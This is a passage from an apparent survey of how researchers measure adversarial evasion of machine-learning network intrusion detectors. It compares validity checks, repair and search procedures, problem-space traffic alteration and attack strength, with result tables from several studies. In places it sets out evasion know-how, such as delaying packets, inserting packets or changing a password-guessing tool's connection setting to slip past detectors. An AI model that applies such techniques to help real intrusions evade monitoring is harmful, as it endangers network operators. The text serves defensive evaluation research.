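|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45% | 58 of 2,942 | 60.2% |
| Timing | PGD | 59.98% | 1,618 of 2,872 | 26.2% |
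| Volume | FGSM | 72.41% | 3,422 of 3,467 | 0.9% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35% | 3,894 of 3,895 | 0.02% |
| Mixed | FGSM | 60.78% | 2,867 of 2,910 | 0.9% |
| Mixed | PGD | 80.85% | 3,865 of 3,871 | 0.1% |

Timing-only and mixed FGSM look equally successful by attack success rate (ASR), but almost all of one attack's successes pass the checks, and almost none of the other's do.

The checks don't show that timing attacks are realistic. Seven of the eight concern only bytes and packet lengths, which a timing attack doesn't change. A timing attack can fail only the check for flows without replies, and every timing violation was of that kind. An altered record would pass even if its average gap between packets exceeded its longest gap.

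Another of their measurements suggests that the timing features were badly distorted. Among the unaltered records, 219 pairs of features were strongly correlated. Timing-only FGSM reversed the direction of 66 of these correlations, while volume-only FGSM reversed none. These reversals are a reason to treat 60.2% as an upper limit on the share of these records for which this attack produces a valid, successful version, although they don't prove that any single record is impossible.

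The volume violations occur because FGSM and PGD don't enforce the relations between features. Two copies of a byte total must change by the same amount to stay equal, and a variance must remain the square of its standard deviation. When Espindola and colleagues altered packets and extracted the records again, every record passed, because the program computed all the features from the same packets.

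A program could also remove these contradictions easily, by copying one byte total over the other and squaring the standard deviation to get the variance. The 0.9% doesn't show whether the repaired record would still evade the detector.

### Discarding, repairing and searching

Suppose an attack turns a malicious flow x into A(x), and a repair routine R turns that into a valid flow. Researchers can then count a success in several ways:

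| Procedure | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| Discarding | A(x) is valid and labelled benign |
| Repairing afterwards | R(A(x)) is labelled benign |
| Searching the feasible set | the search finds any member of F(x) that is labelled benign |

Discarding invalid examples measures how often an attack that ignores the rules happens to obey them. A security team wants to know how often an attacker who knows the rules could succeed, and measuring that requires a search within F(x). Every success that survives discarding lies in F(x), so discarding gives a lower bound, which can be extremely loose, on how often the best search could succeed.

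An attacker who may change both timing and volume may also leave the volume alone, so every successful timing-only evasion is available to this mixed attacker at the same ε and against the same detector. In Espindola and colleagues' results, timing-only FGSM found evasions that passed the eight checks for 2,884 records (60.2%), so a mixed attacker could evade detection on at least that share under the same checks. Discarding invalid successes from mixed FGSM gave a rate of 0.9%.

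Zaro's audit supports a similar conclusion by experiment. In the main runs, the program clipped values to the training range, rounded whole-number features and sorted each minimum, mean and maximum, but it did not enforce arithmetic identities. Zaro then checked eight identities, such as the one for bytes per second, that held for every unaltered test flow. On average, an identity failed in 74% to 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and the budget. The share of flows that broke at least one identity is at least as high.

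Zaro repeated the attacks and recomputed the identities after every step. The table gives detection rates with and without this repair.

| Detector | Worst case at ε ≤ 0.2, without and with repair | Query attack at ε = 0.5, without and with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8%, 99.8% | 99.8%, 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8%, 99.8% | 99.3%, 99.4% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9%, 94.3% | 18.7%, 20.7% |
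| Transformer | 94.6%, 93.2% | 66.7%, 65.6% |

None of the differences at ε = 0.5 is statistically significant. At the smaller budgets, repair lowered the convolutional network's miss rate from 9.1% to 5.7% but raised the transformer's from 5.4% to 6.8%. Shrinking the feasible set can't make the best attack stronger, so the rise probably reflects random variation or an imperfect search. Recomputed features might also fall outside the original budget, which would enlarge the feasible set in some directions.

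At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network missed 81.3% of flows without repair and 79.3% with repair during the attack. Discarding the unrepaired misses that broke the identities would have given a much lower miss rate, between 6% and 21%, if misses broke them as often as altered flows in general did.

Repairing flows only once, at the end, falls between these approaches. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* applies rules for ranges, ordering, protocols and derived features after FGSM or PGD has finished. At ε = 0.1, this lowered FGSM's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. Some repaired flows cross back over the decision boundary because the attack can't adjust to the repair. The paper describes a search restricted to valid flows but leaves it for future work.

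The size of the drop from adding constraints therefore depends heavily on when the program applies them:

| Experiment | When the rules apply | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espindola and colleagues, mixed FGSM | After the attack, discarding violations | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, FGSM | After the attack, repairing violations | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| Zaro, query attack on the convolutional network | After every step | 81.3% | 79.3% |

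The rows differ in detector, budget, rules and definition of success, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. They are consistent with the idea that attacks can usually find a valid evasion when required to.

### Shares of invalid examples

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples were invalid. They ran seven attacks on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, altering only malicious records. They then filtered the results, requiring yes-or-no features to be 0 or 1, exactly one protocol per flow, and a service and connection flag compatible with that protocol. Keeping only valid examples reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%.

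FGSM, BIM and PGD, which tend to change every feature, including categorical ones, produced the highest share of invalid examples. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, produced the lowest. Against a convolutional network, FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool produced no valid examples. Grini and colleagues interpret this as evidence that complex models are more robust. But their filter discards invalid examples without making the attacks search again, so the result could equally mean that these attacks are badly suited to categorical data.

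The 80.3% also can't be compared directly with Zaro's 74% to 93%, because a share of invalid examples is meaningful only alongside the list of rules applied. Grini and colleagues' filter checks categories and yes-or-no values, while Zaro's audit checks arithmetic. Zaro's attacks never alter the protocol or the flags, so their examples would mostly satisfy the rules that FGSM's examples broke on NSL-KDD.

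Grini and colleagues write that they round yes-or-no features to the nearest whole number, but their published procedure converts them to integers. In many programming languages, that conversion drops the decimals, so a TCP indicator of 0.97 would become 0 and the filter would reject the flow. If their code did this, part of the 80.3% would be an artefact of the filter.

### Whether constraints make a detector robust

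One research group has reached opposite conclusions about whether constraints on features make a domain more robust to attack. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues caused over 95% misclassification on network data, about as much as on images, and concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A year later, some of the same researchers found that up to 82% of PGD's examples violated the constraints and that enforcing them restored up to 34% of a model's accuracy, and concluded that constraints do add robustness.

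Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether an attack searches only among valid changes or repairs invalid ones afterward. The 2020 attack changes one influential feature at a time and skips any change that would conflict with the flow's protocol. Even when it could alter only five randomly chosen features, it succeeded about half the time.

In the 2021 experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues ran PGD without applying the rules, then used a solver to try to make each result valid by changing at most 20% of its features. If the solver failed, they counted the example as correctly classified. The 34% comes from a dataset of phishing websites, where the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's examples. Counting those failures as correct classifications could explain most or all of the recovered accuracy.

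The same study includes an attack designed around the rules, which changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of the invalid ones. This supports the earlier view that a suitable attack can work within the constraints.

Stricter rules might have stopped more attacks. The 2020 rules only list which values each feature may take under a given protocol, so they can't require that bytes per second equal bytes divided by duration. When the researchers enforced the 2021 rules at every step of the attack, valid inputs sometimes formed "archipelagos", small separate regions that the attack could not leave.

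An attack can get stuck in an isolated group of valid flows even when better flows exist elsewhere. If it changes one feature at a time and rejects every invalid result, it can never alter a flow's duration, because the rates would no longer match. Recomputing the rates in the same step, as Zhang and colleagues and Zaro do, solves this problem. It doesn't help with categorical features, where moving from one valid combination to another may require several changes at once.

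### Rules that are too loose or too strict

Hand-written rules are usually incomplete. Espindola and colleagues' checks, for example, leave out timing features. The feasible set then contains impossible flows, and the measured attack success rate may be too high.

Rules learned from data can err in the other direction, by forbidding traffic that actually occurs. Sheatsley and colleagues' 2021 method starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any that a real record breaks, which left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD. An unusual but possible flow that never appeared in the data would break some of them. When the researchers learned the rules from the training set alone, 1.7% of the real test records broke at least one. An attacker could use the traffic that such rules wrongly forbid.

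They chose the most permissive version of their rules to avoid underestimating the attacker. Checking any such list against real traffic that wasn't used to write it would show whether the rules are too strict. It would not reveal missing rules, because valid traffic would pass whether or not the list was complete.

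## From altered feature values to working attack traffic

A feature vector can obey every rule in the previous section and still not correspond to a working attack. An attacker has to send packets that produce that vector when the extraction program processes them, and those packets have to do the same harm as the originals. Suppose the invented connection, stretched from 2 seconds to 4.4, was an attempt to guess a password. If the server disconnects anyone who hasn't logged in after 4 seconds, the longer flow can't occur, even though its feature values are consistent with each other. Other altered flows can occur but fail as attacks, like the earlier Slowloris flow whose pauses were too long for the server.

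Researchers call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space and the set of real objects, here packets and traffic, the problem space. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain the difference using a flow's duration. A researcher can raise the number directly in the feature space, but an attacker working in the problem space has to change the malicious program so that its packets, once recorded and summarised, give a longer flow. Apruzzese and colleagues consider problem-space attacks more representative of what real attackers face.

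Converting a target vector back into packets is hard because extraction discards information. Many packet sequences give the same flow record, and some records match no sequence. The extraction program also counts, sorts and groups packets, so an attacker can't compute a gradient through it.

### Four constraints and their side effects

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out the conditions an altered object must satisfy. They tested their framework on Android malware, but it covers any real object z that a program converts into a feature vector φ(z). The last column of the table applies it to network traffic.

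| Constraint | Requirement | Example for network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | An attacker can delay its own packets but not the server's replies |
| Preserved semantics | The original and altered objects behave the same in a set of tests | A port scan still finds the same open ports |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object would accept it as real | An analyst sees nothing odd in the packets |
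| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic clean-up leaves the altered object as it is | A firewall that drops malformed packets doesn't remove the alteration |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics as passing a chosen list of tests. A claim that an attack still works is therefore only as reliable as those tests. For example, a port scan whose probes never arrived would pass a test that counts probes sent, but not one that counts open ports found.

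Meeting the constraints usually changes more features than the attacker intended. If the attacker wants to change the vector x by δ, the altered traffic z′ actually gives

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect features. Suppose an attacker adds three packets to a TCP connection to raise the forward packet count. The server acknowledges them, so the backward packet count rises too. If the network loses one of the three, the attacker's machine sends it again and the forward count may rise by four.

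A program can use the arithmetic identities in the previous section to recompute bytes per second exactly, but side effects such as the number of acknowledgements and repeated packets depend on the server and the network. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker generally can't calculate η in advance, and that adding the same thing to two objects can have different side effects.

Because η doesn't follow the gradient, it can move the score in either direction, so an attack that stops just past the decision boundary may end up back on the malicious side. The smallest successful perturbation is therefore often the easiest for side effects to undo, even though it looks the most impressive.

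### Whether feature-space tests are enough

elShehaby and Matrawy also attacked deeper networks than the one described earlier, and at ε = 0.1 the deepest, with five hidden layers, detected no malicious flows. They changed only feature vectors, and they argue that every problem-space evasion eventually becomes a change of features, so a test in the feature space already measures robustness to problem-space attacks.

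The premise is right. Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of it: altered traffic can evade a detector only if some permitted change to its feature vector does. In their theorem, however, the permitted changes follow from what real objects can do, whereas a researcher may choose ε for other reasons. Let R(x) be all the vectors that altered but still working traffic could produce, and F(x) the feasible set that the researcher searches. The measured success rate is an upper limit on the real one only if both of these conditions hold:

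- F(x) contains all of R(x), so the budget and the changeable features cover everything that real traffic could do.
- The search finds an evasion in F(x) whenever one exists.

elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment guarantees neither. One FGSM step tries a single altered vector per flow at each budget, and no feature may move by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The attack could also change all 78 features without any validity rule, so it may have succeeded with vectors that no traffic could produce. The measured rates could be too high or too low.

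The size of the error may also differ between shallow and deep networks, which matters because the study compares them. Even true upper limits on the attacks' success rates would not show which of two detectors is more vulnerable. If the limits were 30% and 100%, the real success rates could be 25% and 10%.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), by the same researchers, describes changing real packets as extremely difficult and points out that existing problem-space studies did not evaluate whether their examples stayed malicious. In *Introducing Perturb-ability Score (PS) to Enhance Robustness Against Problem-Space Evasion Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) score features by how easily an attacker could change them through real traffic, so that designers can choose hard-to-change ones. A detector built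 on hard-to-change features might do badly in a test that alters them freely but do well against actual traffic.

In *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025) applied two popular attacks to normal and denial-of-service traffic. They suggest that the resulting errors may reflect distorted traffic classes rather than real weaknesses in the detector. For example, an attack might edit the record of a flood until it describes four packets a minute, which is too little traffic to flood a target. The researcher would still count the record as malicious because it started out that way, so a detector that correctly classified it as benign would raise the FNR.

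According to Espindola and colleagues, the same group's *Similarity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that misclassified vectors can contain contradictory features. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training* (2025), Catillo, Pecchia and Villano use a related experiment to question whether training a detector on feature-space adversarial examples protects it against traffic altered before feature extraction.

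If a thorough feature-space search of a wide feasible set finds no evasion, real traffic whose vectors fall in that set can't evade the detector either. A high success rate is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the successful vectors may all lie outside R(x).

### Altering recorded traffic

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure evasion with real packets. A search program altered recordings of six kinds of malicious traffic by changing the timing of the original packets and inserting extra ones, but never deleted or reordered the originals. It extracted the features again from each altered recording and looked for versions whose features resembled a target vector.

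Their main measure compares the number of original malicious packets or flows flagged before and after:

evasion rate = 1 − (flagged after / flagged before)

This equals the attack success rate if everything missed before the attack stays missed. A second measure also counts alarms on the inserted packets, because those alarms can expose an attacker too. In most cases, the second measure was less than 3 points lower.

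Han and colleagues then replayed the original and altered recordings on a test network to check that the attacks still worked. The table combines the two sets of results. The evasion rates were measured against Kitsune, a detector that scores individual packets, with an attacker who knows its features but not its model. "Speed kept" is calculated from the elapsed times they reported or, for the two floods, the bandwidths.

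| Malicious traffic | Evasion rate | Actions completed after alteration | Speed kept | Measured effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | 99.4% | All 8,500 scans | 34% | Same 8 devices found |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed input) | 98.7% | All 5,353 packets | 131% | Not measured |
| Port scan | 97.7% | All 4,810 probes | 24% | Same 3 open ports found |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | Lower bandwidth | 61% | Not measured |
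| Password guessing | 71.8% | All 60 guesses | 25% | Not measured |
| Distributed flood | 55.9% | Lower bandwidth | 64% | Not measured |

Han and colleagues conclude that the effect of the attack stayed the same in all six cases, but they measured it in only two. The inference is reasonable for password guessing, because the same 60 guesses should give the same result if the server accepts them at the slower pace. It is weaker for the floods, because a flood that loses more than a third of its bandwidth might still overwhelm a small server but no longer overwhelm a larger one.

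The distributed flood also shows that a fall in the detector's score is a poor measure of evasion. The score fell by 99.99% on average, but 44% of the detections remained because the original scores were far above the threshold.

Evasion rates depended on the attacker's knowledge and on the detector. An attacker who knew none of Kitsune's features evaded 35.6% of port-scan detections, compared with 97.7% for an attacker who knew more. Against six models that used CICFlowMeter's flow features, evasion rates ranged from 31% to 85% for the botnet traffic and from 26% to 50% for the distributed flood.

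These experiments come closer to a real attack than editing feature vectors does, but Han and colleagues appear to have measured evasion on the altered recordings and used separate replays to check whether the attacks still worked. A live network can delay, drop or repeat packets, so the traffic reaching a detector during a replay might have differed from the recording. Running the detector on traffic captured during the replays would have tested evasion and function in the same run.

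### Changing what the attacker runs

Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, argue that most real attackers can't edit packets that a router has already recorded. They can change only what they do on the computers they control, for example by running a different tool. The researchers began with 316 papers, examined 201 closely and found none that tested evasion this way. Only 12 of the 201 collected their own traffic from a real network.

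Their main experiment uses a password-guessing tool that can be set to make several guesses over one connection or to open a new connection for each guess. They trained five detectors on traffic from one setting and tested them on traffic from the other. Every detector caught at least 99.3% of the flows from the setting it was trained on, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The table gives detection rates for the other setting.

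| Detector | CIC-IDS2017, several guesses to one | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, several to one | Home network, several to one | Home network, one to several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 98.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Verkerken and colleagues ran both variants from the same attacking computer on the home network, which had more than 35 active devices. For the two public datasets, they had to generate the new variant with a network simulator, which may explain some of the misses. The random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also caught none of the simulated traffic from the original variant when the researchers changed the network conditions or the operating system, so its zero in the table may reflect the simulator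 rather than the new setting. The other detectors still caught at least 73% of that traffic, so the simulator alone is unlikely to explain their results.

In further tests on CIC-IDS2017, all five detectors missed every altered flow from a slow denial-of-service tool but caught 57% to 71% of altered port-scan flows. The port-scan percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 68 flows, so differences of a few points between detectors mean little.

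The researchers also tried to imitate the password-guessing variants by editing feature vectors. They reasoned that six guesses per connection would produce about six times as many packets, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and updated the dependent features. The edited vectors were internally consistent, but all three tree-based detectors missed every one. The same detectors caught practically all of the real traffic that the vectors were meant to represent.

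The flow statistics suggest why. Connections with several guesses had only about 1.6 times as many forward packets and 2.6 times as many backward packets, because every connection starts with the same exchange regardless of how many guesses follow. For these three detectors, a feature-space test would have given an FNR of 100% when the real FNR was close to zero.

A test with a small budget could be wrong in the opposite direction. Connections with several guesses lasted about five times as long. (The paper reverses the durations in one place, but this direction fits its account of how the tool works.) An attacker can cause this change with one setting, yet on Zaro's logarithmic scale a fivefold change in a typical feature needs an ε of about 0.5, which Zaro treated as a stress test rather than a realistic budget.

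Verkerken and colleagues assume that the attack still works because both variants send guesses to the same server. They don't report successful logins or guesses per minute, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the extra time and traffic. If each longer connection contained six guesses, making those guesses one after another over separate connections would take about 16% more time (6 / 5.16) and almost four times as many forward packets (6 / 1.6).

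### What replaces ε

In the feature space, ε limits the distance between an original vector and its altered version. When the traffic itself is altered, there is often no such pair of vectors to compare. Espindola and colleagues point out that changing the timing of packets can make the extraction program group them into flows differently. They could not match each record from the altered packets to an original, so they did not calculate an attack success rate for the altered traffic. There is also no obvious way to measure the size of a switch from one tool to another.

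Where researchers can match the vectors, distance may be a reasonable guide to the effort an attack takes. Han and colleagues altered botnet traffic to approach randomly chosen target vectors, and found a correlation of 0.87 between each target's distance and the extra time and packets needed. However, they kept only cases in which the search got more than 70% of the way to its target, and all of the cases used the same kind of alteration. The relationship may not hold across different kinds of alteration, since a change that took little effort in the password-guessing experiment moved some features a long way.

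Limits on the traffic itself are easier to interpret. Han and colleagues allowed at most one inserted packet for every two originals, and let the altered traffic take up to five times as long. A port scan that originally took five and a half minutes could take up to 27 minutes. A stricter budget of one inserted packet for every five originals and twice the time lowered the evasion rate by 20 to 30 percentage points in most cases. These are cost budgets of the kind discussed earlier.

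*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) limits changes in packet timing according to how much the gaps between a flow's packets already vary, so an irregular flow can be changed more than a steady one. Detection fell for flows with enough packets but hardly changed for other categories, so an average over all malicious traffic would depend heavily on how many long flows the test set contains.

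A useful description of an altered attack would give the added delay, the added packets and bytes, and the loss of speed. Speed needs its own measurement because an attacker who runs several connections at once can delay each one without slowing the whole attack as much.

### Counting evasion and function together

Espindola and colleagues conclude that a claim about a detector's vulnerability needs evidence that modified traffic evades it, produces a compatible feature vector and keeps its malicious function. An end-to-end success rate can combine these requirements. Its unit is an attempt, such as a complete port scan or a complete series of password guesses:

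end-to-end success rate = attempts that evade and still work / attempts that worked and were detected before alteration

An attack attempt evades detection if the detector raises no alarm on any of its traffic, including inserted packets. The attack still works if it has the same effect on the target and keeps at least a stated share of its original speed. The detector has to score traffic captured in the same run where researchers check the effect. They then don't need to test separately whether real traffic could produce the feature vectors, because the vectors came from real packets.

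Separate rates for evasion and function can't replace this measurement. If a share e of the altered attempts evade and a share f still work, the share that do both lies between

e + f − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of e and f

With e = 80% and f = 70%, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Multiplying the two gives 56%, but that assumes they are independent. They may well not be, since a larger alteration can make an attack both harder to detect and less effective. For example, Longari and colleagues' altered car messages often lost their intended effect when they evaded detection.

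The result can depend heavily on how much of its original speed an altered attack must keep. If the requirement were half, only the fuzzing and the two floods in Han and colleagues' experiments would qualify. The botnet scan and port scan would fail despite evasion rates above 97%. If the requirement were a fifth, all six attacks would qualify. Researchers could report the end-to-end rate at several cut-offs instead of choosing one.

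The samples will be small, as they are when counting whole intrusions. If none of 20 independent attempts succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate would still be 14%. Twenty runs of one tool with the same settings would also be weak evidence about other tools.

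## Error rates as the budget grows, and the strength of the attack

Researchers who measure the false negative rate (FNR) at several budgets can plot it as a curve, with the budget ε on the horizontal axis and the FNR on the vertical one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) drew such curves for detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Their budget was the number of keywords an attacker could add to a file, and they kept the false positive rate fixed along the curve. They call this kind of plot a security evaluation curve.

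The FNR measured at each budget depends on the attack as well as the detector. An attack finds only some of the evasions that exist, so the measured FNR is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve within the same rules. Some simple checks can show when an attack misses many evasions.

### Why the worst-case curve cannot fall

The worst-case FNR at budget ε is the share of malicious flows x whose feasible set F_ε(x) contains at least one altered flow that the detector labels benign.

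Take two budgets, ε₁ < ε₂. Any altered flow within ε₁ of the original is also within ε₂, and the constraints on valid traffic don't depend on the budget. The smaller feasible set therefore lies inside the larger one:

F_ε₁(x) ⊆ F_ε₂(x)

A flow that can evade at ε₁ can evade at ε₂ with the same alteration, so no flow drops out of the count as the budget grows:

worst-case FNR(ε₁) ≤ worst-case FNR(ε₂)

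At ε = 0 the only candidate is the unaltered flow, so the curve starts at the ordinary FNR. The proof requires the same detector, threshold, flows, norm, scale and constraints at every budget. If a researcher draws a new sample of flows for each budget, the measured FNR could fall slightly by chance.

Let d(x) be the smallest budget at which a malicious flow x can evade the detector. The worst-case FNR at ε is then the share of malicious flows with d(x) ≤ ε. Suppose five flows have smallest budgets of 0 (the detector already misses this flow), 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and infinity (no permitted change hides this flow). The FNR is 20% at ε = 0, 40% at 0.01 and 80% from 0.03 onwards.

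### A measured curve that falls

Espindola and colleagues found that when FGSM could change both timing and volume features, it hid fewer records at budgets above 0.05 than at 0.05. They calculated every success rate from the same 4,788 initially detected records, so the drop must come from FGSM's search for perturbations.

The attack's settings may explain this result. FGSM computes one direction for each record, and the paper's version then tries 30 equally spaced distances along it, up to ε. At ε = 0.05 the distances are multiples of about 0.0017, and at ε = 0.1 they are multiples of about 0.0033. The first search would therefore find an evasion that works only at distances between 0.0015 and 0.002, but the second would miss it. A rerun with finer steps could test this inference.

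One attack's feasible set can also contain another's at the same budget. The mixed attack can use every volume-only evasion, yet at ε = 0.1 mixed FGSM succeeded on 60.8% of records and volume-only FGSM on 72.4%. Volume-only PGD succeeded on 81.4%, so the best mixed attack would succeed on at least that share if contradictory feature values are allowed, as they were in these runs.

Researchers can repair such results without running new experiments by counting a record as evaded at ε if any attack hid it at that budget or a smaller one, including attacks restricted to fewer features. The repaired curve never falls as ε grows, which removes the warning sign, so the original results should appear beside it.

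### A universal perturbation that beat tailored ones

Unlike a universal perturbation, a per-flow attack can choose a different change for each flow. Let h(x, δ) be 1 if change δ hides flow x and 0 otherwise. For n malicious flows and the same set of permitted changes,

max over δ of (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ, δ) ≤ (1/n) Σ (max over δ of h(xᵢ, δ))

The left side is the best universal attack and the right side is the best per-flow attack. The per-flow attacker can always use the universal change, so the right side can't be smaller.

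Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order. At ε = 0.025, the per-flow attacks, FGSM and BIM, gave an FNR of about 20%, compared with 35% for the plain universal perturbation and about 70% for the customized one. As they describe the experiments, all four attacks had the same L∞ budget, five free features and recalculation rule. A per-flow attack could therefore have reached an FNR of at least 70% at that budget, at least 50 points higher than FGSM and BIM did.

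The 70% is an average over 80 runs. The best run did at least that well, and an attacker who tried all 80 perturbations on each flow might do better. Zhang and colleagues' customized perturbation outperformed the two attacks they ran that were tailored to each input, FGSM and BIM. Their conclusion that it outperforms tailored attacks is too broad, because no universal perturbation can outperform the best tailored attack. Someone who read only the FGSM and BIM results would have badly underestimated the risk to this detector.

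BIM did no better than FGSM's single step, which is a warning sign because BIM could take up to 100 steps and recompute the gradient each time. Neither attack improved as the budget rose from 0.005 to 0.025. One likely cause is that both follow a gradient that ignores the eight recalculated features. But the gradients used for the universal perturbations also ignore these features, so the choice of loss function probably matters too. A simple improvement would be to start BIM from the universal perturbation and keep whichever version evades detection.

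### Five attacks on one detector

Zaro ran several attacks on the same convolutional network with the same 42 changeable features. The table gives the FNR at each budget.

| Attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| FGSM, transferred | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 21.1% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 24.2% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 78.0% |
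| Query attack | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9.1% | 81.3% |

At ε = 0.5, how robust the network appeared depended heavily on the attack used to test it. It detected 96.7% of malicious flows under random signs, 75.8% under transferred PGD, 22.0% under white-box PGD and 18.7% under the query attack.

The random-sign test moves each changeable feature up or down by ε at random, ignoring the detector. This control separates the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction. In the earlier weighted-sum example, with n equal weights of size m, coordinated changes shift the score by εmn, while random changes mostly cancel and typically shift it by εm√n. With 42 features, the coordinated shift is about 6.5 times as large. If random signs did as much damage as PGD, either the detector would be fragile to noise in general or PGD would not be working.

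The query attack's lead over white-box PGD is less certain than it looks in the table. Zaro ran PGD on 14,642 flows per seed but ran the slower query attack on only 2,253. Botnet and web-attack flows, on which the neural networks did worst, make up about 11% of the smaller sample and under 2% of the larger one. The results also vary between seeds. At ε = 0.5, the network's detection rate under the query attack ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%.

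A query attack can still beat a white-box one. PGD is only one way of using the gradient, and Zaro's version took ten steps. The experiment also rounds packet counts to whole numbers, which could undo PGD's small steps more easily than the query attack's full-sized ones. A detector that withstands PGD may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks, including black-box ones. Raj and colleagues write that a model that withstands white-box attacks will necessarily resist weaker black-box ones, which would be true if the white-box attack found every evasion.

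Counting a flow as missed if any of the attacks hid it is a stricter test than Zaro's worst-case score, which uses only the single attack that did the most damage overall. At ε = 0.2, the query attack hid 9.1% of the flows it was tried on and PGD hid 3.0%. If these rates held for the same sample and the two attacks hid different flows, the combined FNR would be about 12%.

### When a broken attack looks like a robust detector

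Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how an unsuitable attack can make a weak detector look strong. They attacked random forests and XGBoost with three query methods. ZOO estimates each entry of the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring how the loss responds:

estimated gradient for feature j = (loss after changing feature j by a small h − original loss) / h

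A tree ensemble's score is flat between thresholds, so the estimated gradient is usually zero and gives the attack no useful direction. Square Attack moves random groups of features to the edge of the budget and keeps a move if the loss rises, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient. HopSkipJump uses only the detector's labels and searches along the boundary between them.

The researchers summarise each curve with a robustness index, the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. A higher index suggests a more robust detector. The table gives their results on the three network traffic datasets.

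| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy before attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
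| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

XGBoost on HIKARI-2021 appears to lose almost no accuracy under ZOO, but its average accuracy under Square Attack is below 50%. The choice of attack also changes which detector looks better. On both NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, XGBoost does much better than the random forest under ZOO but slightly worse under Square Attack.

More computing time would not have exposed the problem. ZOO already used about 860 queries per flow on UNSW-NB15, compared with 150 for Square Attack. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, Rajhans and Khawarey raised the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. This showed only that the attack had stopped making progress, although researchers often treat a result that stops changing with more steps as a sign that the search is complete.

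The index loses information. A detector scores 0.5 if its accuracy is 100% up to half the maximum budget and zero beyond it, but also if its accuracy is 50% at every budget. The index also depends on the largest budget tested and, because it averages accuracy, on the class mix. The FNR at each budget would be more informative.

PGD can fail too. In the same study, it did less damage than FGSM to a neural network on UNSW-NB15, with an index of 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to the way PGD trims its steps at small budgets. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, whereas FGSM always uses the whole budget. In a further test with steps of 0.05, PGD became the stronger attack, with an index of 0.679 compared with 0.713 for FGSM.

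Readers can check this by multiplying the number of steps by the step size and dividing by ε. The result is 0.33 for that PGD run at its largest budget, 1 for Espindola and colleagues, 5 for Zhang and colleagues and 10 for Raj and colleagues. If the result is below 1, the attack can't use its full budget. If it is exactly 1, a feature reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. Restarting PGD from several random points is another common safeguard, which Espindola and colleagues left for future work.

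### Unlimited budgets and fixed features

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend several such checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. One is to give the attack an unlimited budget. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different image, so an attack that ever fails with an unlimited budget is faulty.

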